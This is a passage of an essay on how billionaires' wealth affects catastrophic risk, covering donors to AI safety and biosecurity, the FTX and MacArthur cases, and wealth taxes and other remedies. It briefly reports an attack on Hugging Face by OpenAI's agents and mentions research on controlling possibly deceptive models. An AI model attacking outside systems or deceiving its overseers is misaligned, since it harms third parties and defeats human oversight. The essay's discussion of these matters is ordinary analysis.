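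Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian studied this problem in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). They showed that voluntary funding of a shared benefit rises when the people who already contribute become richer as a group. A simple version of their model has *n* people with equal shares of a total wealth *W*. All of them would like the group to spend a fraction *a* of that wealth on safety, but each decides alone how much to give. Together they give

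aW / (n(1 − a) + a).

Suppose *W* is $20 billion and *a* is 5%. One person who owns all of it gives $1 billion. If a thousand people own $20 million each, they give only about $1 million in total, because each relies on the others to give. Real people are less calculating, and many enjoy giving, so the true gap is probably much smaller.

In the same model, a government that taxed the thousand people and spent what they all wanted would also provide $1 billion. The argument for billionaire donors therefore depends on governments failing to do this.

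### Who pays

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

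Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of the video-calling service Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and other channels. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in grants for that year. He had promised to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether, or $42 million.

| Donor and purpose | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
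| Coefficient Giving, AI safety and security | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million in part of the year |
| Tallinn, all causes | $51 million | $34 million in the main round | $20–40 million expected in the main round |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $7.6 million | About $41 million | At least $1 billion pledged over a year |

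The first two rows come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Exact shares can't be calculated because there is no reliable total for the whole field. Of the combined total of Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grants and Tallinn's giving, Coefficient's share was about 80% in 2024 and 92% in 2025, and could reach 97% in 2026. These figures slightly exaggerate the change, because Tallinn also gives outside his main round.

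Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made one enormous gift instead of regular ones. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose creators had sent him half the supply without asking. Politico's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (2024) valued the gift at about thirteen times what Tallinn gave in 2024. In 2023 the institute organised the open letter calling for a pause, which Musk signed.

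The OpenAI Foundation could eventually outspend all the billionaires who fund existential-risk reduction. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. So far the foundation has done little about existential risk. Its 2024 grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund that has since closed and $950,000 for safety research at the University of California, Berkeley. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after OpenAI created its for-profit arm.

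The OpenAI Foundation has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", but has set no deadline. The $1 billion it pledged in March 2026 is less than 1% of its stake in OpenAI, and covers medicine, jobs and community programmes as well as safety. In October it announced $50 million for 163 local charities, arts groups and news organisations, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). These grants may be worthwhile, but they should not count as spending on existential risk.

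### What the money has produced

The most convincing result concerns mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had previously worked towards creating such organisms, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build them. Coefficient's biosecurity team has helped to reduce this risk. No company would have profited from the warning, and few government agencies have a budget for such a little-known danger.

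Donors have also funded training. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first class had five fellows. Coefficient reports that MATS now takes about 100 people at a time, several times a year, and that, by MATS's own count, over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security.

Some grantees examine AI companies from outside. METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be deceptive, both investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for AI alignment research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1.5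 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences.

Most of this evidence is about activity, and a trained researcher or published paper doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. Many MATS graduates also work for the companies that build frontier AI, where they may make models both safer and easier to sell. Still, even a small reduction in risk could justify the spending. If $1 billion bought the 0.01-percentage-point reduction imagined earlier for a pathogen programme, and the danger was extinction, each life saved in expectation would cost about $1,200. Nobody can tell whether the real reduction is that large.

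### FTX and the MacArthur Foundation

A field with very few donors can suddenly lose much of its income. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By September it had committed about $160 million, nearly as much as Coefficient committed to AI safety two years later. In November customers discovered that FTX did not have their money, and the company filed for bankruptcy. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants.

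Some grantees had to return money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's managers can recover certain payments for its creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects on existential risk, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, decided to return $1.25 million. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for help, which kept some projects running but made the field more dependent on one donor.

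The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear policy was slower and more orderly. The foundation's money came from John D. MacArthur, an insurance billionaire who died in 1978. It had been the largest private funder of nuclear policy work, and in some years it supplied around half of the private money in the field, according to a 2021 report in Politico. An evaluation had found that its programme was unlikely to reach its main goals. The foundation announced that it would leave the field by the end of 2023, and gave a final $30 million in grants.

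Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated that all private spending on nuclear security came to only about $47 million a year. Other donors could have replaced the MacArthur Foundation's share cheaply, but they were slow to do so. Russia invaded Ukraine before MacArthur's final grants ended, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. The foundation's departure left fewer independent experts on nuclear war as the danger was growing, though more funding for think tanks would probably not have saved the treaty. Neither voters nor governments had any say in the foundation's decision to leave.

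Dependence on a donor can cause problems even without a collapse. Tallinn's pledge rose and fell with the price of ether, and Good Ventures' wealth depends partly on technology shares. Tallinn now offers some grants only if applicants raise money elsewhere, and Coefficient is looking for other large donors. Both measures should help if the new donors' fortunes come from different sources.

### Donors who financed AI companies

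Several people who feared advanced AI also helped fund its development. Tallinn invested in the AI laboratory DeepMind, but his fund joined only the second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1%, as he explained in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. DeepMind would almost certainly have existed without that money.

Elon Musk was an investor in DeepMind. After Google bought the company in 2014, he worried about Google's control of it and helped to found OpenAI as a rival. OpenAI says he gave it less than $45 million. In 2015 he also gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety.

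In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wanted to gain influence over safety as well as fund research. Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy had helped to establish, joined the board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. The donors' money had therefore helped to put a critic of Altman on the board, but he was reinstated after the vote.

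The most important case is Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it gave safety too little attention. Tallinn led its first large funding round, worth $124 million, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, and Moskovitz also took part. A year later Bankman-Fried's companies invested $500 million, three times what his Future Fund committed to charity. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the stake for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

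Tallinn told Semafor that his aim was "to displace money that doesn't care". This strategy is weaker than it sounds, because a displaced investor can fund a competitor instead. If nobody else would have funded the company, the donor has displaced nothing and has helped to create another AI developer. Tallinn saw this risk at the time, calling Anthropic "proliferation" as well as "this safety-focused thing", and by 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed".

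In the race model described earlier, a third equal team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% if skill and enmity are both 1 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capability. The model assumes that all teams care equally about safety, but Anthropic's founders probably cared more than most. Anthropic has published research that rivals can use, endorsed a state AI law and called for a slower pace. But it also helped make the race a close one and dropped its promise to pause.

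Anthropic's founders might have raised the money elsewhere, or might have stayed at OpenAI and made it either safer or faster, so no one can calculate the donors' net effect. But the investments look much harder to defend than the grants, because they gave their backers little power to stop a company and certainly added resources to the AI race. If the investments did reduce the danger, it was because Anthropic changed how the rest of the industry behaves, and there is still little evidence that it did.

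AI profits and safety funding will become more closely linked. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Coefficient expects a possible surge of new donations. At the March valuation, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the OpenAI Foundation $13 billion, thirteen times its current pledge. A charity in that position has a strong financial reason not to fund a campaign to stop AI development, even if its directors are honest.

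### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

Money may also influence what researchers count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that one set of values dominates the field. They call it the techno-utopian approach, and it has three parts:

- Transhumanism values the development of beings with much longer and better lives than ours.
- Total utilitarianism aims to maximise the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives.
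- Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the very distant future.

These values affect Bostrom's influential account of existential risk, which includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Under this definition, a billion years of peaceful, sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction in a nuclear war would be. Cremer and Kemp reasonably doubt that most people would agree. They also fear that such a view could justify dangerous measures, such as mass surveillance, for the sake of a vast imagined future.

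As evidence that few people share these values, *Democratising Risk* cites a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. As evidence about money, the paper lists donations. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks. It had also given $55 million to the Georgetown centre and over $14 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. The 2024 version of the paper adds that rich donors often hold advisory positions.

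The list doesn't show that donors changed anyone's conclusions. Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in 2002, long before most of this money arrived, and donors may simply have funded researchers who already agreed with them. Cremer and Kemp could answer that such funding still shapes the field, because researchers with other views would struggle to make a career in it. They also wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that senior scholars had privately warned them that critics could lose funding. On the other hand, when they wrote the paper, Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp worked at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded, so the donors' money indirectly helped to pay for their criticism.

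Another reply is that people can worry about these risks without accepting longtermism. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk* (2022) that if a catastrophe may kill everyone within a few decades, ordinary concern for people now alive is reason enough to prevent it. This is convincing for engineered pandemics and AI, if the forecasts are right, but it is a weaker defence of how donors divide money between dangers, since their values and forecasts can still favour one over another.

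Tallinn's fund is a small test of whether a rich donor can share control. In 2025, twelve outside advisers estimated how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant. Tallinn then specified how much to defer to each adviser, and software combined their judgements. Three advisers concerned with fairness recommended $1.8 million in grants, while three concerned with freedom recommended almost $14 million. The fund had expected each group to recommend $2–4 million.

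The process let people with different views recommend grants, but Tallinn decided how much weight each had and could adjust the final amounts. The largest recommendation, about $2 million, went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, got $30,000. The smaller sum may reflect ALLFED's needs or its chances of success, but the advisers and the donor made the choice without having to persuade the public. As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp propose that citizens deliberate about which risks matter. This would give outsiders real influence over the goals, but it might also shift money from strange dangers, such as mirror bacteria, to familiar ones.

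### Public funding of the same work

Governments spend far more than donors on some catastrophic risks. The United States spends roughly $2.5 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, about fifty times Ruhl's figure for private nuclear funding. Donors outspend governments on AI risk, however. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies of its kind, has about £66 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

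Asteroids are the clearest case in which public funding worked better than private donations. After Congress asked NASA to look for asteroids at least a kilometre wide, astronomers found over 90% of those near the earth's orbit, and none is on course to hit us in the next century. The B612 Foundation, a charity that former astronauts helped to found, tried to raise about $450 million for a private telescope to find smaller ones. A rich donor could have paid for it, but B612 failed to raise the money, and NASA is now building a similar telescope.

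Private donors can move faster than government funders. Coefficient Giving first spoke with the founder of an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety, and approved $10 million for it 12 days later. A typical Coefficient grant needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigates it. The US National Science Foundation aims to decide within six months and asks outside scientists to review most proposals. Its process is better at catching mistakes, but the delay could be harmful if AI develops as quickly as Coefficient's staff expect.

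Donors can also fund critics of governments. A defence ministry is unlikely to pay researchers who argue that its own weapons are unnecessary, so MacArthur's departure mattered even though its grants were small compared with government budgets. Private and government money may work best together. In 1991 the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation built on Andrew Carnegie's steel fortune, made a small grant for a Harvard study of the dangers from the collapsing Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. The study helped two senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, pass a law that funded work to secure and dismantle those weapons. The resulting programme, which only a government could have carried out, deactivated more than 7,600 warheads.

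### Whether donors would survive redistribution

One objection to Schmidt and Juijn's argument for more equal incomes is that redistribution might remove the donors who pay for safety. They answer that large donors would remain if income inequality fell. This is a good answer for the modest changes in disposable income that they discuss. A country can become noticeably more equal by paying higher benefits to poor families, and Moskovitz would still own nearly all his shares.

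The answer is much weaker against a tax on billionaires' wealth. A yearly tax of 2% on a donor who has $20 billion and intends to give it all away would take $400 million in the first year, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. Because the donor would otherwise have given that money away, nearly every dollar of tax eventually comes out of charity. Moskovitz and Tuna are close to this case, since they intend to spend their fortune within their lifetimes, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*. A billionaire who gives nothing to existential-risk reduction could pay the same tax without reducing its funding.

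The design of the tax would matter too. If it exempted money already in a foundation, Good Ventures could keep spending what it holds, and other donors would have a reason to give sooner. A tax that started at $1 billion would hardly affect less wealthy donors, possibly including Tallinn.

Governments could replace the donations lost to a wealth tax with a small part of its revenue. A 2% tax on the $19.7 trillion that UBS attributes to the world's billionaires would raise about $390 billion a year if nobody avoided it. The AI safety, biosecurity and Tallinn grants expected in 2026 come to about $1.2 billion, or 0.3% of that. They would equal about 0.7% of the revenue if the United States alone taxed its billionaires. Schmidt and Juijn's conclusion could therefore still hold under a wealth tax if governments reserved that much for the same work and let independent bodies distribute it. Governments'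 record on AI suggests that they would not do so automatically.

A wealth tax would also take money from billionaires who spend it in ways that may increase the risk. Musk spent $445 million on the 2026 elections, more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in all of 2025. The donors' good work is therefore a much stronger reason to protect safety funding than to leave every large fortune untaxed.

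## Taxing extreme wealth to reduce catastrophic risk

People who blame billionaires for catastrophic risk most often propose taxing their wealth. Such a tax reduces the risk only if it weakens one of the mechanisms by which fortunes are supposed to cause harm. It might be fair, or pay for hospitals, without doing that.

### Zucman's minimum tax

Gabriel Zucman drew up the best-known proposal for taxing extreme wealth in 2024 for the G20. Every billionaire would pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, and any income tax would count towards that minimum. In 2025, seven Nobel laureates supported the idea in *Le Monde*. According to Common Dreams' *2% Wealth Tax on Just 3,000 Billionaires Could Raise $250 Billion*, they put the income tax of the ultra-rich at about 0.6% of their wealth in the United States and 0.1% in France. An American with $10 billion who paid $60 million in income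 tax would owe another $140 million. The laureates expected the tax to raise about $250 billion a year from 3,000 people.

A French version would have applied to fortunes above €100 million, held by about 1,800 households. The National Assembly passed it in February 2025, the Senate blocked it in June, and the Assembly rejected it in October, according to Impacto Castex's *París reúne a premios Nobel en una cumbre contra la oligarquía*. The economist François Geerolf argues that owners could avoid the tax by putting their shares in holding companies. He expects it to raise €2–6 billion a year, not the €20 billion its supporters predict, according to Caras y Caretas' *Más de cien académicos piden un impuesto mínimo a los ultrarricos*. Supporters reply that the tax would count wealth held in any form.

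Even if nobody avoided it, the tax would probably only slow the growth of the largest fortunes. According to the Paris Manifesto, *Against the international oligarchy* (2026), which Zucman initiated, the wealth of the richest 0.0001% of the population rose from 3% of world output in 1987 to 17% in 2026. It therefore grew about 4.5% a year faster than the world economy. If those households had paid an extra 2% of their wealth in tax every year and nothing else had changed, their wealth would now equal about 8% of world output.

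### California's Proposition 40

In November 2026, Californians voted on a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of the state's billionaires, excluding real estate and some retirement savings. A health workers' union sponsored it, mainly to replace federal money for health care. Voters rejected it by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

The tax would have applied to anyone living in California on 1 January 2026. According to CBS News, a Stanford study found that billionaires who had already left the state held $540 billion, about 30% of its billionaire wealth. The study concluded that the tax might raise about $30 billion instead of the $100 billion its supporters expected. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz backed the tax anyway, noting that California had attracted more venture funding since the proposal appeared.

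The campaigns spent more than $400 million on Proposition 40 and two rival measures, over 90% of it against the tax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire tax rejected on concern squeezing California's ultra-rich would harm the economy* (2026). Opponents therefore spent at least $360 million. If the tax would have cost them $30 billion, this spending was worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of defeat by 1.2 percentage points. It is difficult to reduce elite capture with a wealth tax because the people it targets have the money and the motive to defeat it.

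However, the money may not have decided the result. Governor Gavin Newsom, the California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood also opposed the tax, and voters rejected one of the two rival measures that the same donors supported. They passed the other, Proposition 42, with 52% of the vote, according to KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box*. Proposition 42 limits new state taxes on personal assets, so a wealth tax is now harder to introduce than it was before the campaign.

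### Robeyns's upper limit

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns would go much further. In *Limitarianism* (2024) she argues that nobody should have more than about 10 million euros or dollars, at least in a country with good public services. She thinks money above the limit adds little to its owner's life and could meet other people's urgent needs. Her democratic argument, that very rich people can turn money into political power, is more relevant to catastrophic risk. In *Having Too Much* (2017), she doubted that campaign finance rules could prevent this, because rich people also have influence through the media, think tanks and personal contacts. She treats the limit as a goal to guide policy, and doesn't demand an immediate 100% tax on everything above it.

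Under a wealth limit of $10 million, nobody could personally finance a frontier AI developer or a fleet of geoengineering aircraft. A founder could own at most 0.001% of a company worth $1 trillion. But somebody else would have to own the rest, and the company would still need a chief executive, who might hold no shares, like Altman at OpenAI. Rich people could also combine their money. If a thousand people at the limit each gave 1% of their wealth to a super PAC, it would have $100 million.

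### A trillion-dollar fortune after 20 years

Suppose a founder owns $1 trillion of shares in one company, which earn 7.5% a year after existing taxes, and reinvests everything. After 20 years the fortune, in trillions of dollars, is

1.075²⁰ ≈ 4.2 without a wealth tax, and

(1.075 × 0.98)²⁰ ≈ 2.8 with an extra 2% tax at the end of each year.

The tax reduces the final fortune by a third, but the founder still ends up nearly three times as rich as at the start. To stop the fortune growing, the tax would have to be about 7% a year. Zucman's version, a minimum tax, would have less effect than the full 2%. If the founder already paid income tax equal to 0.6% of the fortune, it would add 1.4%, and the fortune would reach about $3.2 trillion.

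Control can change even less. Suppose the founder pays by selling 2% of the shares each year and the company issues no new ones. After 20 years the founder has two-thirds of the original stake. Shares with ten votes normally become ordinary shares when a founder sells them, so the results depend on the type of share:

| Founder's stake at the start | Votes at the start | Votes after 20 years of the tax |
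|---|---|---|
| 42%, with one vote per share | 42% | 28% |
| 42%, with ten votes per share | 88% | 80% |
| 13%, with ten votes per share | 60% | 49% |
| 13%, with ten votes per share, plus enough non-voting shares to pay the tax | 60% | 60% |

The last two rows resemble Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta. In September 2026 he told the board that he planned to sell his California home because paying Proposition 40's tax might force him to sell voting shares. The Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026) reports that the company announced a new class of non-voting stock in October. Every shareholder will get one new share for each existing one. Zuckerberg may sell a fifth of his new shares immediately, which is 10% of his total stake and roughly twice what he would have owed in tax. If Meta let him sell all of them, he could pay a 2% annual tax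 for about 34 years without losing any votes. Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) notes that ordinary shareholders had no say in the change because Zuckerberg could approve it alone.

Meta says the new non-voting stock is mainly for raising money. It expects to need hundreds of billions of dollars for its AI plans, according to The Korea Times' *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (2026). Selling the stock will let it raise that money without reducing Zuckerberg's share of the votes. Meta might have created the stock anyway, but the threat of a tax on his wealth gave it another reason to protect his control of an AI developer. A law allowing only one vote per share would affect that control much more directly than a wealth tax would, though it would also make it harder for a cautious founder to overrule impatient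 shareholders.

### Trammell and Patel on full automation

The most ambitious argument for taxing capital concerns a future in which machines can do all the work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow indefinitely unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past because capital needed workers. A worker has little use for a third hammer, so as rich people accumulated equipment, each piece earned less and wages rose. Owners of capital in developed countries have usually received between 20% and 40% of national income. If robots could replace workers, extra capital would remain useful, and the owners' share would approach 100%.

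The argument depends on three main assumptions:

- Labour: machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People may still work, but production doesn't need them.
- Saving: some people persistently save more than others and leave their fortunes to heirs who do the same, perhaps because a trust prevents them from spending quickly.
- Returns: rich investors earn more than small savers, partly because they can invest in private companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

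Trammell and Patel suggest that even if everyone saved the same proportion and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might reach 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving and returns would increase inequality further.

How quickly this happens depends on the size of those differences. Suppose the richest group owns 10% of the world's capital, and its capital grows by 10% a year while everyone else's grows by 8%. The group would own half of the total after about 120 years. A 2% annual tax on its wealth would be just enough to stop its share from rising. If automation increased the two growth rates to 50% and 40%, the group would own half after 32 years, and keeping its share from rising would require an annual tax of nearly 7%.

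Trammell and Patel want the tax to be worldwide because investors could put their new capital in low-tax countries. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and earns 5% a year, moving all new investment to one of them doubles that country's relative share in about a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes one year. Tax havens today have few workers, which limits how much industry they can attract, but automated factories could operate almost anywhere. A successful haven might become powerful enough to ignore sanctions. Dangerous AI systems could also move there along with the factories, which would be a safety problem.

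They admit that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, because growth in an automated economy would depend directly on saving. They therefore particularly favour taxing large inheritances. People seem to care less about their heirs' money than their own, and about half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to spend.

### Objections to the automation argument

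It is uncertain whether workers' share of income would disappear. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, derive a condition that determines whether all income goes to the owners of capital, so automating every task is not enough by itself to produce that outcome. Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, questions both the disappearance of labour's share and the need for a global tax. He separates several issues, including how quickly equipment wears out and who really pays a tax on capital.

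Owners must replace old machines before they get richer. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value each year. If such a chip earned 35% of its price in a year, its owner would have a net gain of only 5%. Economists often object that workers bear part of a tax on capital, because companies invest less, which lowers wages. That objection is strong today but would be much weaker if few people depended on wages.

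Whether a wealth tax must be worldwide also depends on its design. A country can tax its residents on everything they own, wherever it is, so moving a factory abroad would not reduce the tax unless the owner left too. California's billionaires found it fairly easy to leave the state, but leaving the United States is harder, since it taxes its citizens wherever they live and charges many rich people when they give up citizenship. One large country could therefore tax its great fortunes without a global agreement, though fortunes elsewhere would keep growing.

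A commenter on the essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the more basic objection that AI systems might end up owning the capital themselves. A tax on human billionaires would then miss the main danger. The assumption about saving could also fail if heirs divided fortunes among many children, gave them away or spent them.

Policies that raise low incomes can still leave power concentrated. Bond and Kremens prefer a tax-funded basic income, which could keep everyone comfortable while a few people owned all the machines. Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving but would still let capital ownership become completely concentrated. Preventing lock-in would require redistributing the capital itself or changing who controls it.

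### Taxes as a defence against AI

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei made "a pragmatic argument" for billionaires to support higher taxes on AI wealth. He warned that if they didn't help design a good tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. His argument is about avoiding a political backlash, and would hold even if AI posed no risk of extinction. Altman has instead proposed giving everyone access to computing power, and Musk wants the government to send people generous cheques. These proposals would spread the benefits of AI without giving the recipients a say in how companies develop it.

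Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, thinks a handful of super-rich people using AI to set up a worldwide police state is a more realistic catastrophe than AI agents turning on their creators. To prevent this, he wants a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes. He doesn't name a rate in his article, which matters because at 2%, the founder in the earlier example would still have $2.8 trillion after 20 years and might still control the company's AI.

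The First Paris Summit Against International Oligarchy, held on 21 November 2026, came closer to addressing control, with sessions on AI ownership, the media and taxes. The Paris Manifesto, published with it, describes extreme wealth as "above all, control over the course of the world's major corporations", and gives the decision to develop AI as an example. Its signatories, who include Robeyns, want a minimum tax, stronger protection for independent media, and international, non-private ownership of AI companies. According to Caras y Caretas, the online summary sets no tax rate and doesn't explain how the new ownership would work. The ownership demand fits the manifesto's diagnosis better than the tax does, since a 2% tax leaves most shareholders' control intact.

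### Matching remedies to mechanisms

The five mechanisms need different remedies, and each remedy can create dangers of its own:

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave alone | How it could raise risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | How fast fortunes grow, and how much money governments can redistribute | Most voting control and company lobbying | Less private money for safety research; owners may move to places with weaker rules |
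| Limits on political spending | How far money can influence elections | Lobbying, media ownership and unsafe launches | Those in power could use the rules against their critics |
| Liability with compulsory insurance | How much a company loses if it harms others | Damage too large for any insurer | Companies may hide accidents that could raise their premiums |
| Licensing | Who can stop dangerous training or a release | Fortunes, and projects outside the law's reach | A captured regulator may approve unsafe systems and reassure the public |
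| Competition law | One company's chance of dominating | Harm to outsiders | More equal competitors may race harder |
| Public ownership | Who appoints the managers and receives the profits | Rivalry between states | A ruler could use the AI to stay in power |

A wealth tax is best suited to addressing weakened cooperation, provided that governments give the money to poorer people. Based on UBS's figures, a full 2% tax on American billionaires would raise about $173 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 for each person in the poorer half of the US population. Distributing this money would noticeably reduce income inequality, but the effect on catastrophic risk is uncertain.

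The same tax would do little to reduce political spending. The $445 million that Musk spent on the 2026 elections was 0.05% of his fortune. A 2% tax would have cost him about $18 billion and left him enough to spend that amount nearly 2,000 times. A direct limit on spending would be more effective, but the US Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not cap independent spending on elections. A limit would also have restricted Public First, which supports stricter AI laws, and would not have stopped the lobbyists who helped to rewrite New York's RAISE Act.

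Compulsory insurance would make companies bear more of the harm they cause. If the $1 trillion company in the earlier launch example had to buy $500 billion of insurance at a fair price, the highest risk worth taking for the company would fall from 10% to 6.7%, still far above the 0.1% worth taking for society. Insurance for American nuclear plants also covers only part of the possible harm. Each plant must carry about $500 million of private insurance, and after a serious accident all of them contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost around ten times that.

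Insurers may do more good by inspecting their customers. In the nineteenth century, steam boiler insurers sent engineers to examine the boilers, and they had many explosions to learn from. An insurer of AI companies could learn from break-ins and other small accidents, but it has no record of catastrophes to base prices on.

Licensing is the most direct way to stop a company from launching something that would be profitable for it but too dangerous for everyone else, because a public authority can refuse permission before any harm occurs. It would apply equally to a company owned by a billionaire and one owned by pension funds. Common Dreams reports that the economist Jeffrey Sachs wants Congress to stop AI companies from selling shares to the public until it has enacted licensing, independent safety evaluation, liability and financial backstops. But a licensing authority needs experts who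 don't depend on the companies, and courts that can stop a president from using the authority to take control of those companies.

Competition policies can have conflicting effects. The writer Naomi Klein and the comedian Ilana Glazer want to block further share offerings and mergers by big technology companies, according to Common Dreams. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for fast-growing companies to go public, so that small investors can share in their returns. Blocking a share offering might deprive a company of money it would use to race its rivals, but it would also leave the profits with its existing private owners.

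Public ownership would change who controls a company more than any tax would, but a state can be as reckless as a company. The Soviet Union owned the biological weapons plant at Sverdlovsk that released anthrax in 1979, killing at least 66 people, and its government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. International ownership of AI, as the Paris Manifesto proposes, would make it harder for one ruler to take control or hide an accident. It would also require the United States and China to give up control of their leading developers, and neither has shown any sign of agreeing.
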